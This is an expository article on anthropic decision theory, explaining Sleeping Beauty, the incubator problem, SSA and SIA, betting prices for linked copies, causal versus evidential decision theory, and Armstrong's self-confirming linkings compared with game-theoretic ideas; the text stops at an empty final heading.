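# Linked decisions between copies of an agent, and self-confirming linkings in anthropic decision theory

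## Copies, uncertain location and the decision they face

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Most of its problems involve one agent, but some involve several copies of an agent that share the same memories and way of reasoning, face the same choice and cannot communicate. These copies will often decide alike, and decision theorists disagree about whether each copy may rely on this while it is still deciding.

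Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which he published in 2011 and revised in 2017, answers with beliefs that he calls linkings. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two or more agents could reach, for instance "we will both decide the same". Some linkings come true when all the agents concerned believe them, because the belief leads the agents to decisions that fit it. Armstrong calls these self-confirming, and they are the ones his theory accepts. ("Anthropic" is a word from cosmology, for reasoning that starts from the fact that one exists as an observer at all.)

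Nearly all of the debate uses a few simple thought experiments. The copies in them can be separate people, or the same person at different times if she keeps losing her memory.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The best-known story has one person and two days. As Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, tells it, some researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so that no waking feels any different from another. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? (The name is Robert Stalnaker's. He had met examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel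 Rubinstein had printed the same problem in 1997 without choosing an answer.)

One answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking up.

Elga's answer is 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence (degree of belief). If she instead learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday in any case and could just as well toss the fair coin that evening. Heads and Monday therefore deserves the same credence as tails and Monday. The three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3. Elga accepts the odd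 consequence that on Sunday Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads, but knows both that it will be 1/3 by Monday and that she will have learned nothing in between that rules out any possible world.

The incubator problem is similar to Sleeping Beauty, but the coin determines how many people are created instead of how many times one person wakes. It comes from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one man, who has a black beard, or two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, so nobody can see his own beard. In Bostrom's version, the machine creates the single man on tails. Armstrong swaps the outcomes to match Sleeping Beauty, with one copy on heads and two on tails, and the figures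 below use his version. The incubator has an advantage over Sleeping Beauty because its copies exist at the same time, which avoids the question of whether Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty are one agent or two.

Bostrom also named the two usual ways of assigning probabilities here. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the probabilities that an outsider would give to the possible worlds, then treat yourself as a random observer within whichever world is real. His simplest illustration is a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of his cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so your existence favours worlds with many observers. The two assumptions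 give the same answer in the dungeon, which has a hundred prisoners whatever the colours, but they differ when the coin toss determines how many observers there are.

| | Heads (the only waking, or the only man) | Tails, Monday (or black beard) | Tails, Tuesday (or white beard) | Heads, after learning "Monday" (or "black beard") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

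SSA starts to look strange in the last column. A Beauty who learns that it is Monday eliminates a quarter of her probability, all of it on tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. Some philosophers say 1/2 both before and after the news. Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, calls them double halfers and points out that they have to redefine conditional probability to hold this view. The SSA row also assumes that only the copies count as observers. If a trillion bystanders belong to the same class in both worlds, the SSA answer to Beauty's question falls to almost exactly 1/3.

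SIA also has a problem, because it favours populous worlds before any observations are made. Bostrom rejects SIA, and Barlow notes that, with some plausible extensions, it leads to certainty that the universe is infinite.

The dispute is still open. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 by imagining an outsider, Prince Probability. Before he enters any laboratory, the prince knows that Beauty wakes at least once, and his credence in heads is 1/2. When he walks in and finds her awake, it drops to 1/3, since tails makes such a meeting twice as likely. On this argument, Beauty has the same evidence as the prince, so her credence should also be 1/3. A halfer can reply that their evidence differs, because the prince might have found Beauty asleep and she could never have observed that. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) defends 1/2, both for the ordinary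 coin and for a quantum version.

### The coupon bet

We can ask what Beauty should do without first settling what she should believe. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers to sell her, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. In the incubator, every copy gets the same offer. How much should she be willing to pay?

For an ordinary bettor the answer would be the probability of tails, so someone who thinks tails has a chance of 1/2 should pay up to 50p. This does not follow for Beauty, because she gets the offer twice if the coin landed tails. If she accepts now, she will presumably accept the other time too, since she is the same person with the same information. Her price therefore also depends on whether she should take the other purchase into account when she decides about this one, and on whether she cares how it turns out if it happens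 on another day or to another copy in another room. Barlow says this is why betting arguments have not settled what Beauty's credence should be.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a bet that wins Beauty $60 on heads and loses her $40 each time she makes it on tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2 and she considers only the bet in front of her, its expected value is 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40, a gain of $10, so she should take it. If she has the same credence but reckons that on tails she will make the bet on both days, the tails loss is $80 and the expected value is a loss of $10, so she should refuse.

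If Beauty has a credence of 1/3 in heads and considers only the bet in front of her, she expects 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40, a loss of about $6.67. She refuses, like the halfer who counted both bets. The thirder gives tails twice the weight of heads, while the halfer counts the tails stake twice, so an observer could not tell from their bets which credence each one held.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs? (2017)* compares credences of 1/2 and 1/3 over the class of decision problems in which the payoffs from separate wakings add up. A thirder who considers only what her present act causes will always maximise her total expected payout in these problems, but a halfer who does the same sometimes will not. This favours 1/3 only if Beauty ought to maximise the total over all wakings, which depends on what she wants. The price she should pay for the coupon also depends on what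 she wants, and is 50p for some Beauties and about 67p for others.

### What the copies want from each other

Armstrong distinguishes four attitudes.

- A non-indexical agent serves a single cause and does not care which copy advances it. One might picture a Beauty who will give all her winnings to the same charity whichever day it is. (The 2011 paper has "selfless" for this.)
- A total utilitarian adds up the gains and losses of all the copies in the world.
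- An average utilitarian takes the same sum and divides it by the number of copies.
- A selfish agent counts only what happens to itself.

Suppose the coupon costs 40p, the coin has landed tails, and both copies buy. Each copy gains 60p. The non-indexical agent counts this as £1.20 for its cause, and the total utilitarian counts it as £1.20 of benefit to the copies, so the second buyer doubles the stakes for both of them. The average utilitarian and the selfish agent value the outcome at 60p, the same as if there were only one buyer. On heads, the only buyer loses 40p, and all four agents value that loss equally.

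Agents whose attitudes agree about the coupon can still value other outcomes differently. If one copy wins £1 and the other wins nothing, an average utilitarian values the outcome at 50p whichever copy she is, while a selfish agent values it at £1 if she is the winner and at nothing if she isn't. A total utilitarian cares whether the copies are comfortable, while a non-indexical agent cares only so far as their comfort affects the cause.

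"Selfish" also has an unusual meaning in Beauty's story. Ordinarily, a selfish person cares a great deal about what happens to her on Tuesday. Here, each awakening counts as a separate agent, so a selfish Beauty on Monday doesn't care about Tuesday's bank balance. Such indifference would be odd in one person with amnesia, though it is familiar between two men in two rooms.

Identical copies of an agent need not want the same things. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who have the same character and the same creed, "my country comes first", but belong to rival countries. Their minds are indistinguishable from the inside, yet one is working for the victory that the other is working to prevent. Their goals differ because "my" is an indexical, a word whose reference shifts with the speaker. Selfish copies differ in the same way, since each wants money for "me" and means a different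 person by it. Two non-indexical copies have the same goal, because either could state it without using such a word.

Agents can be alike in how they reason, in which outcome they want, or in both.

### Playing against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game for selfish copies with opposed interests. Two players each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with the first player's given first.

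| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 2. If the second player is a copy of the first, the outcomes in which one defects and the other cooperates look very unlikely, so some people think the choice is between 2 each and 1 each. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces this version to Steven Brams (1975) and David Lewis (1979), and also cites Douglas Hofstadter (1983). It involves no coin toss and no uncertainty about location, only the question of what one copy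 may infer about the other's choice from its own.

Two decision theories give opposite answers to that question. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, so the calculation also includes whatever the act is evidence for.

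Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent following EDT takes only the opaque box, because people who do so can expect $1,000,000, while people who take both can expect $1,000. An agent following CDT takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

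In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, CDT favours defecting and EDT favours cooperating, a disagreement much older than Armstrong's theory. The two rules disagree in the same way about Beauty's $60 bet. If she bets now, that is excellent evidence that she also bets on the other day, so under EDT she counts the $80 loss and refuses. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends CDT, arguing that EDT's figure of −$10 measures only how welcome it would be to learn that she had bet, while a rational agent should consider what the bet causes.

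### Where the idea of a self-confirming linking comes from

Armstrong came to this from anthropics. On 1 November 2011, *Anthropic decision theory I* (Armstrong, 2011) announced a near-final version of a paper on Sleeping Beauty and related problems, and began a series of forum posts setting out its argument. The fifth post is titled "Linking and ADT", and the whole series is now collected in *Anthropic Decision Theory* (Armstrong, 2021). A technical report followed, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Anthropics* (2012), whose subtitle, "why probability isn't enough", sums up the programme fairly. Armstrong proposed working out directly what Beauty should do, instead of asking what credence she should have. This would use only non-anthropic probabilities, the ones an outsider would give, with no adjustment for one's own existence.

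To do that he needed an account of when one copy may treat another's decision as tied to its own. The 2011 paper defines decisions as linked if the agents can prove that they will decide the same, even after taking into account that they know of the link. The belief in the link must therefore still hold when the agents act on it, which anticipates the "self-confirming linkings" of the 2017 revision. In a footnote to that revision, he concedes that a situation may have more than one such linking, and that causal decision theory has one too.

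## How the decisions of identical copies are linked

Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma have four possible joint decisions: both cooperate, both defect, or either one cooperates while the other defects. The belief "we will both decide the same" rules out the two mixed outcomes, so it is a linking as Armstrong defines it in his 2017 revision. "We will decide differently" would also be a linking, since it rules out the two outcomes in which the copies match.

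Under the 2017 definition, a linking may be false, and one agent may believe it while the other doesn't. The 2011 definition was stricter because it required proof that the agents would agree. Without that requirement, an agent needs a separate reason to accept a linking, which the self-confirmation test must provide.

### Agreement with and without a link

Agents often agree by coincidence. If Beauty finds a £20 note on the pavement she will pick it up, and so would a man off the street. Her copy would do the same. Armstrong separates the two cases by asking what would happen if Beauty left the money where it was. The stranger would still pick his up, but the copy would leave hers, because any line of thought that led Beauty to leave the note would run through the copy's head as well. (He allows that quantum and chaotic effects make the copies drift apart in the end, but thinks that few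 decisions are sensitive to such noise.)

A causal decision theorist need not accept this test. Suppose both copies pick up the money. To work out what would have happened if Beauty had left hers, the causal theorist holds fixed everything her act does not cause, including the copy's choice to pick up the money. Someone who treats Beauty's act as evidence about the copy would expect the copy to leave the money if Beauty left hers. The example therefore shows what Armstrong means by a link, but doesn't give his opponents a reason to rely on one. He knows this dispute is old and tries to avoid it by discussing programs instead of people.

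### Module M

We can model the agent as a deterministic program, A, that takes a description of its situation as input and outputs a decision. Programs can contain or reconstruct their own source code (a trick called quining), so A can compare itself with another program, B. Armstrong supposes that A includes a line he calls module M. With this line, if B is identical to A, A assumes that both will give identical outputs on identical inputs, and bases its decision on that assumption.

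In the prisoner's dilemma, A now compares two outcomes, both cooperating for 2 each or both defecting for 1 each, and it cooperates. B contains the same module and does the same calculation, so it also cooperates. A's assumption was true, because identical deterministic programs always give the same output on the same input. Showing this doesn't require settling what would have happened if one copy had acted differently.

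If module M is removed from B and nothing else changes, B reasons that defecting earns one unit more whatever A does, so it defects. If A overlooks the missing module and treats B as a duplicate, A cooperates and gets 0, while B gets 3. A's prediction that they would choose alike is false because A acts on it. If A had ignored the prediction when choosing, both programs would have defected and the prediction would have been correct. The two programs have to match in everything that affects the decision, including any belief about whether they match.

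Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already described a program much like this. In his imaginary tournament, each player receives its opponent's code before they play. A program he calls MIRROR cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To show that such a program is possible, Howard writes one that consists of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. It recognises a copy of itself by checking that the other program consists of the quoted text followed by the quotation. It therefore never has to simulate the other program, which would risk an infinite regress as each tried to run the other.

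In a tournament of five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect, each program plays every other once. A program that always defects gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 points from each of its four twins and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Howard does not conclude that cooperation is rational for people, and he says that he makes no direct assumption of rationality. MIRROR follows a rule to cooperate once it recognises its twin, whereas module M in Armstrong's program supplies only a belief about the twin, and A has to work out what follows. A program with module M could therefore buy coupons as well as play this one game.

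### Davis's argument and superrationality

Howard traces the idea behind these programs to Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 without pressing it hard, and then to the philosopher Lawrence Davis, who discussed it in 1977. Two completely rational players who face the same situation will reason alike and so make the same decision. If the first player defects, both get 1, and if she cooperates, both get 2, so she should cooperate.

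Davis's players need not be duplicates, because he assumes that rationality is enough to make them choose alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a game against an exact replica, wired so that both players must do the same thing, as the extreme case of his argument. It contrasts this with the usual causal argument for defecting. The game theorist Ken Binmore published an extended rebuttal of Davis in 1994. He had also suggested studying games between players who can read each other's code, which gave Howard the idea for his tournament.

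Howard points out how much the argument depends on what the players know about each other. It assumes what game theorists call common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This knowledge matters because, if both players are rational but the second doubts whether the first is, the second can no longer infer that her choice will be matched, so she may defect. If the first player knows of this doubt, she also loses her reason to expect a match. Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, accordingly presents Davis's conclusion as the conditional claim that reason prescribes cooperation in a single game if certain conditions hold.

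The best-known version of the idea is superrationality, from a June 1983 column in *Scientific American* that Hofstadter (1985) reprinted with its sequel. He argues that once you know you are a typical member of a class of people, you must act as if your own action were going to be multiplied many times over, because it will be. He claims that reasoning is universal among rational thinkers, so if it leads him to cooperate, it will lead the others to cooperate too. He does not mean that one person's choice causes everyone else's, and in a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality* he says that he is not endorsing "any mystical kind of causality".

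*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) defines an act as superrationally justifiable if, among the outcomes in which all players do the same thing, it gives every player the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that act is cooperation. But the definition does not always favour the players. In one of the paper's examples, two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Superrational players get nothing if each must pick a definite act, but they average 1/2 each if both toss a coin.

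Players who reason alike may need to act differently, which they can do by randomizing. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, if exactly one person in a group sends in a letter, that person wins a large cash prize. Otherwise nobody wins anything. If there are n people, Hofstadter's superrational method is for each to roll an n-sided die and send the letter only if one particular face comes up. They all follow the same procedure, but their rolls can differ, so one person may send a letter while the others don't.

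He also ran a similar test on his readers, the Luring Lottery, which let them claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. He calculated that they would have done best if each had rolled a die with 6,667 faces and entered once only if a chosen face came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. 1,133 asked for one entry, but 14 asked for a googolplex, which reduced the prize to practically zero. Most participants in his earlier trial of the prisoner's dilemma had also defected. These results don't refute an argument about ideal reasoners, but they show how badly one can go wrong by assuming that other people reason the same way. Identical copies avoid this problem, because each can tell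 how the other reasons from how she reasons herself.

### What linked copies pay for the coupon

The coupon costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. We assume that the copies are linked, so either all of them buy or none do, and we use the outsider's probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin. Refusing has a value of zero in every case.

For a non-indexical Beauty, heads means one purchase and a loss of £x for her cause. Tails means two purchases, each with a profit of £(1 − x), so her cause gains £2(1 − x). The expected value of buying is

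½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x.

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67p. A total utilitarian adds up the profits of the two copies, so she does the same calculation and has the same limit.

An average utilitarian divides the tails profit of £2(1 − x) by the two copies who share it. For her the expected value is

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p. At a price of 60p, the total utilitarian expects to gain 10p by buying and the average utilitarian expects to lose 10p. They agree about the coin and about the link.

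Suppose the incubator runs a million times and every man it creates guesses "tails". About two thirds of the guesses will be right, because each tails run produces two guesses and each heads run produces one. If we instead score each run once, about half of the scores will be right. Armstrong remarks that long-run frequencies cannot settle whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3, since each way of counting favours a different answer. Choosing between the two counts has the same structure as choosing between adding and averaging.

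Armstrong gives an example in which one woman would average over her own days. She takes her winnings as chocolate, which she eats at once, and values only the memory of pleasure. When someone wakes her a week later, she remembers only one of the two days, so on tails she remembers one treat instead of two.

The most an average utilitarian will pay depends on whom she includes in the average. If she also cares about bystanders who never receive an offer, a second winning copy adds its gain to the total but barely enlarges the population she divides by. Her limit is 50p with no bystanders and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as their number grows. SSA behaves in the same way when its class of observers includes more people. An average utilitarian who cares only about copies of herself can ignore the bystanders.

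### The principles behind the prices

These calculations rely on the assumption, made without argument, that the copies' decisions are linked. Armstrong wants to derive the prices from principles that a reader might accept without having a view on linking, and the 2017 revision contains three such principles.

The first, diachronic consistency, concerns one agent at two times. If her preferences stay the same, the earlier self should never give up anything of value to change what the later self will do. The principle covers conditional decisions, such as "buy if you have seen tails", so the later self can still respond to what she has learned. Someone could exploit an agent who violated it by selling her something now and predictably buying it back later at a profit.

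In the standard story, this principle is enough for every Beauty who shares a goal with her other self. On Sunday she knows that she will get one offer on heads and two on tails, so she can work out which policy she wants to follow on waking. A non-indexical Beauty wants to buy at any price under £2/3. If she were going to refuse at 60p when she woke, she would pay something on Sunday to prevent it, and the principle rules that out. The Sunday calculation needs no theory of how copies are linked, because on Sunday there is only one Beauty and she is choosing a policy for both days. By the same reasoning, an average utilitarian buys at any price under £1/2.

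In the incubator problem, the machine creates the men after the coin toss, so there is no earlier self who could have chosen for them, as Beauty could on Sunday. Armstrong therefore adds the principle of irrelevant outside details, which lets us carry over the answer from a case that differs only in something outside the decision, such as the presence of an initial Beauty who goes to sleep beforehand. The 2011 paper derives the same result from an imagined extra copy outside the experiment, who has the same information and preferences as the others and would pay nothing to change what they do.

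Some readers may think this begs the question, since the disputes in anthropics are largely about whether adding or removing observers makes a difference. Armstrong acknowledges this objection in the 2011 paper and proposes instead that identical agents with the same preferences should decide as if they were a single agent controlling all their linked decisions at once. He finds this more intuitive, but it comes much closer to assuming the link outright.

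The first two principles require shared preferences, so they do not apply to selfish copies, each of whom wants money for herself and doesn't mind what the other gets. Selfish copies need a third principle, the principle of irrelevant inside details. It applies to two situations with the same worlds, the same probabilities, the same number of agents and the same possible linked decisions. If each linked decision is also worth the same to the agents in both situations, and they all know this, they should decide the same way in both.

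The 2011 argument applies this to a selfish Beauty by comparing her with an average utilitarian. If all copies buy, the selfish agent loses £x on heads and makes £(1 − x) on tails. The average utilitarian values those outcomes the same way and should pay up to 50p, so the selfish agent should too.

Armstrong checks the 50p figure against a case called Sleeping Anti-Beauty, in which the two copies hate each other, perhaps because they will have to fight to the death afterwards. Each counts the other's profit as her own loss. On tails, both copies buy and each makes £(1 − x), so the gains cancel out. On heads, there is no rival, and the single copy loses £x. Anti-Beauty should therefore refuse to pay anything, and she bets as if she were certain of heads. Her tails value is 0, while a non-indexical agent's is 2(1 − x). A selfish agent is midway between them, with a tails value of 1 − x, which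 again leads to 50p.

### The causal theorist's objection

The principle of irrelevant inside details compares only linked decisions, and a causal theorist will object to this. Suppose the coin has landed tails and one copy buys while the other refuses. A selfish buyer values this outcome at £(1 − x), and an average utilitarian values it at half as much. The principle leaves this difference out, but it matters to a causal theorist because she evaluates a purchase by holding the other copy's choice fixed and asking what her own choice adds. She denies the link that the principle assumes, so she does not accept that the selfish copy and the average utilitarian are in equivalent situations.

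Armstrong replies that if the copies are identical deterministic algorithms with identical inputs, one cannot buy while the other refuses. A copy who leaves that outcome out of her calculation is therefore relying on a true belief.

The causal theorist can accept all of this. In the prisoner's dilemma she already expects both copies to defect, yet she still evaluates defection by comparing it with an outcome that will never happen, in which she alone cooperates. She and Armstrong disagree about whether an agent may ignore such outcomes while deciding, and the truth of the belief does not settle that. His derivation is therefore more persuasive for copies who share a goal and once had a Sunday self than for selfish copies, because in the first case it relies on diachronic consistency.

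### Two kinds of selfishness

The 2011 paper gave selfish agents a single price, 50p. The 2017 revision adds a second, 67p, because after 2011 some contributors to the forum where Armstrong had published his posts found an argument for it. The first version of that argument involved gnomes, and a later version did not.

The incubator might create two men, Jack and Roger. On tails it creates both, and on heads it creates only one of them, with equal chances for each. Jack is selfish and doesn't care about worlds in which he never exists. If he buys at a price of £x, he has a 1/2 chance of making £(1 − x) on tails and a 1/4 chance of being the only man created and losing £x. In the remaining case, which also has a chance of 1/4, only Roger is created, and Jack gives his losses no weight. The expected value of buying is therefore ½(1 − x) + ¼(−x), which is positive for prices below £2/3.

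Armstrong first thought this argument sound, then noticed that it depended heavily on giving the men different names. In the original problem, they are strictly identical. If Roger has every memory and habit that Jack would have had, Jack may see no real difference between a heads world in which he wakes up in the room and one in which his perfect double does. He will then count the double's loss as his own, and his limit will return to 50p.

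In the 2017 revision, Armstrong calls these attitudes physical and psychological selfishness. A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body, while a psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever has the right mind. Armstrong compares the two in a table, and the version below shows the value to Jack if every man created buys the coupon.

| | Probability | Physically selfish Jack | Psychologically selfish Jack |
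|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack created | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger created | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both created | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value of buying | | ½ − ¾x | ½ − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Only the second row differs. A physically selfish Jack has the same limit as a non-indexical agent, but for a different reason. The non-indexical agent counts the profit on tails twice, while Jack counts it once and gives the loss on heads half its weight, because on heads he may not be there. Both use only outside probabilities.

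In ordinary life the two attitudes coincide, because each of us has one body and one continuous stream of memories. Armstrong concluded from the forum discussion that "selfish" only partly describes what someone values, and that it no longer determines what they should do once copies appear. The two attitudes also diverge in other cases, such as a teleporter that scans a man, builds a duplicate far away and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish man would happily step in, but a physically selfish man might not.

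One participant in the discussion still thought something was wrong with the 50p answer. A man who will pay only 50p knows that he must be either Jack or Roger. If he learned which, and then cared only about the man of that name, he would pay 67p, whichever name it was. It therefore seems odd that he should wait to learn his name before paying that much. Armstrong replied that the oddity disappears if the man treats his decisions as linked, but the critic was not persuaded. The psychologically selfish man has a simpler answer, which is that learning his name does not change what he cares about and so gives him no reason to raise his price.

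The 2017 revision does not apply the distinction consistently. One of its examples is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who must bet on whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion, when physics favours neither. Under SIA, he should bet on the larger universe at odds of about a trillion to one. Armstrong argues that such odds make sense for a total utilitarian, whose winnings are multiplied across all the other philosophers making the same bet, but that a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds. This is right if the philosopher is psychologically selfish, but a physically selfish one is far more likely to have been born at all in the larger universe, so by the reasoning that led to Jack's 67p, he should accept odds of about a trillion to one.

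## When a linking is self-confirming

Since linkings can be false, an agent needs a way to tell which ones to rely on. Armstrong calls a linking self-confirming if the agents concerned, when they all believe it, reach decisions that make it true. This definition doesn't mention copies, so it would also cover two strangers if they shared the belief and it led them to decisions that made it true.

### Running the test

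To test whether a linking is self-confirming, we suppose that every agent involved believes it and work out what each would choose, given what she wants. We then check whether the linking allows the resulting joint decision.

It helps to write this with sets. Let X be the set of acts open to the first agent and Y the set open to the second. A joint decision is a pair (x, y), and X × Y is the set of all such pairs. A linking is a subset L of X × Y, made up of the pairs that it allows. Write x(L) for the act that the first agent would choose if she believed L, and y(L) for the act that the second would choose. The linking is self-confirming if

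(x(L), y(L)) ∈ L,

which means that the pair they actually choose belongs to L.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, each agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D). The linking "we will decide the same" is the set {(C, C), (D, D)}. As with module M, each agent compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so both cooperate. The result, (C, C), is in the set, so the linking is self-confirming.

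"We will decide oppositely" is the set {(C, D), (D, C)}. An agent who believes this expects 3 if she defects, because her copy will cooperate, and 0 if she cooperates. So she defects, and so does her copy. Because both act on the belief, it turns out false. The result is (D, D), which is not in the set, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 she expected.

The test assumes that all the agents believe the linking. If only one of them does, even a self-confirming linking can be false, as it was when the program cooperated with a near-duplicate that lacked module M. An agent would need some other way to find out whether the others share her belief.

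The outcome of the test also depends on the stakes. Armstrong considers a group of presumptuous philosophers, some of them altruistic total utilitarians and some selfish. Suppose the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion, and each can take a bet that wins £1 if the universe is the larger one and loses £1,000 if it is the smaller. They all believe "either all of us will bet or none of us will". The altruist bets, because he counts £1 for every philosopher in the larger universe. The selfish philosopher counts only his own £1, so he refuses, and the linking fails the test. If the possible loss were only 50p, both kinds of philosopher would bet and the same linking would pass.

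An agent's preferences don't always determine her choice. In the game where two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike, an agent who believes "we will decide oppositely" expects 1 from either act, so she has to break the tie some other way. If her copy is an exact, deterministic duplicate, it will break the tie the same way, so the linking fails and they get nothing. "We will decide the same" is self-confirming in this game, although it also leaves them with nothing.

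### From proof to shared belief

Under anthropic decision theory, as Armstrong defined it in 2017, an agent implements a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using non-anthropic probabilities. In the coupon problem, the copies can implement the linking "all of us will buy or none of us will", and the prices of 67p and 50p follow from what they want.

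In the 2011 version, which required proof of a link, an agent first had to find all the decisions linked with its own and then choose as if it controlled all of them. The agents therefore had to discover a link that already existed, whereas in the 2017 version they create the link by believing in it.

The 2011 paper already contains most of the later test, in a line of code that Armstrong calls module N. A program with this line considers the hypothesis that its decision is linked with another program's, and calculates what each would decide if both accepted the hypothesis. It accepts if the two decisions are the same and the other program also has module N. Module M applied only to identical programs, but module N can link different programs if they reach the same decision.

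In 2011, Armstrong could claim that his procedure was deterministic, because the class of decisions that an agent can prove to be linked with its own is fixed. He presented this as an advantage over SSA, whose answers depend on the choice of a class of observers. The 2017 definition replaces proof with shared belief, and several linkings can pass its test for the same agents. An instruction to implement "a" self-confirming linking doesn't select one, so the theory may depend on a choice among linkings instead of a choice among classes of observers.

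### Similar terms in game theory

"Self-confirming" already had a different use in game theory. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) describe a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to what he believes about the others' play, and his beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. They may be wrong about what would happen in other circumstances. If the players repeat the game, none of them sees anything that contradicts his beliefs.

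Suppose a shopkeeper never asks her landlord to lower the rent, because she believes he would evict her for asking. In fact he would agree, but her false belief stops her from asking, so she never finds out.

A self-confirming linking differs from a self-confirming equilibrium in why the beliefs are correct. In the equilibrium, beliefs about observed behaviour are correct because repeated experience would have exposed any mistakes. Copies of an agent may decide only once and observe nothing, and their linking is correct because it shaped their decisions. The two ideas also give different results in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who chooses a best response takes the other's play as given, and defecting is the best response to any belief about the other player, so the only self-confirming equilibrium is for both to defect. Copies who believe "we will decide the same" both cooperate.

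Still, neither condition requires correct beliefs about acts that nobody performs. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls false beliefs about such acts "superstitions". It describes the same error in economic policy, where a government may be wrong about how people would respond to a measure it has never tried. Players with such a superstition can remain in a bad equilibrium indefinitely, like the shopkeeper who keeps paying too much rent.

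Armstrong compares self-confirming linkings to "self-committing" statements, a term from the study of cheap talk, which is communication that doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) call a declaration of intent self-committing if, assuming the hearer believes it, the speaker does best by doing as she said. They call it self-revealing if a speaker who expected to be believed would make it only when she had that intention.

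A declaration can be self-committing without being self-revealing, as this version of the stag hunt shows. Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8. Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. The announcement is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag too, and Artemis then does best by keeping her word, getting 9 rather than 8. But it is not self-revealing, because even if Artemis secretly meant to hunt hare, she would want Calliope to hunt stag, which would raise Artemis's payoff from 7 to 8. Calliope therefore has some reason to doubt the announcement, and some theorists think that self-commitment alone does little to make an announcement credible.

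Copies who can't communicate can't lie to each other, so this doubt doesn't arise for them. A more important difference is that in the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" is not self-committing, but "We will decide the same" is self-confirming. The statement is not self-committing because the speaker does better by defecting whether or not the hearer believes her. We test the statement by holding the hearer's act fixed and asking how the speaker should respond, whereas we test the linking by letting the act an agent expects from the other vary with her own.

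### Linkings that exclude nothing

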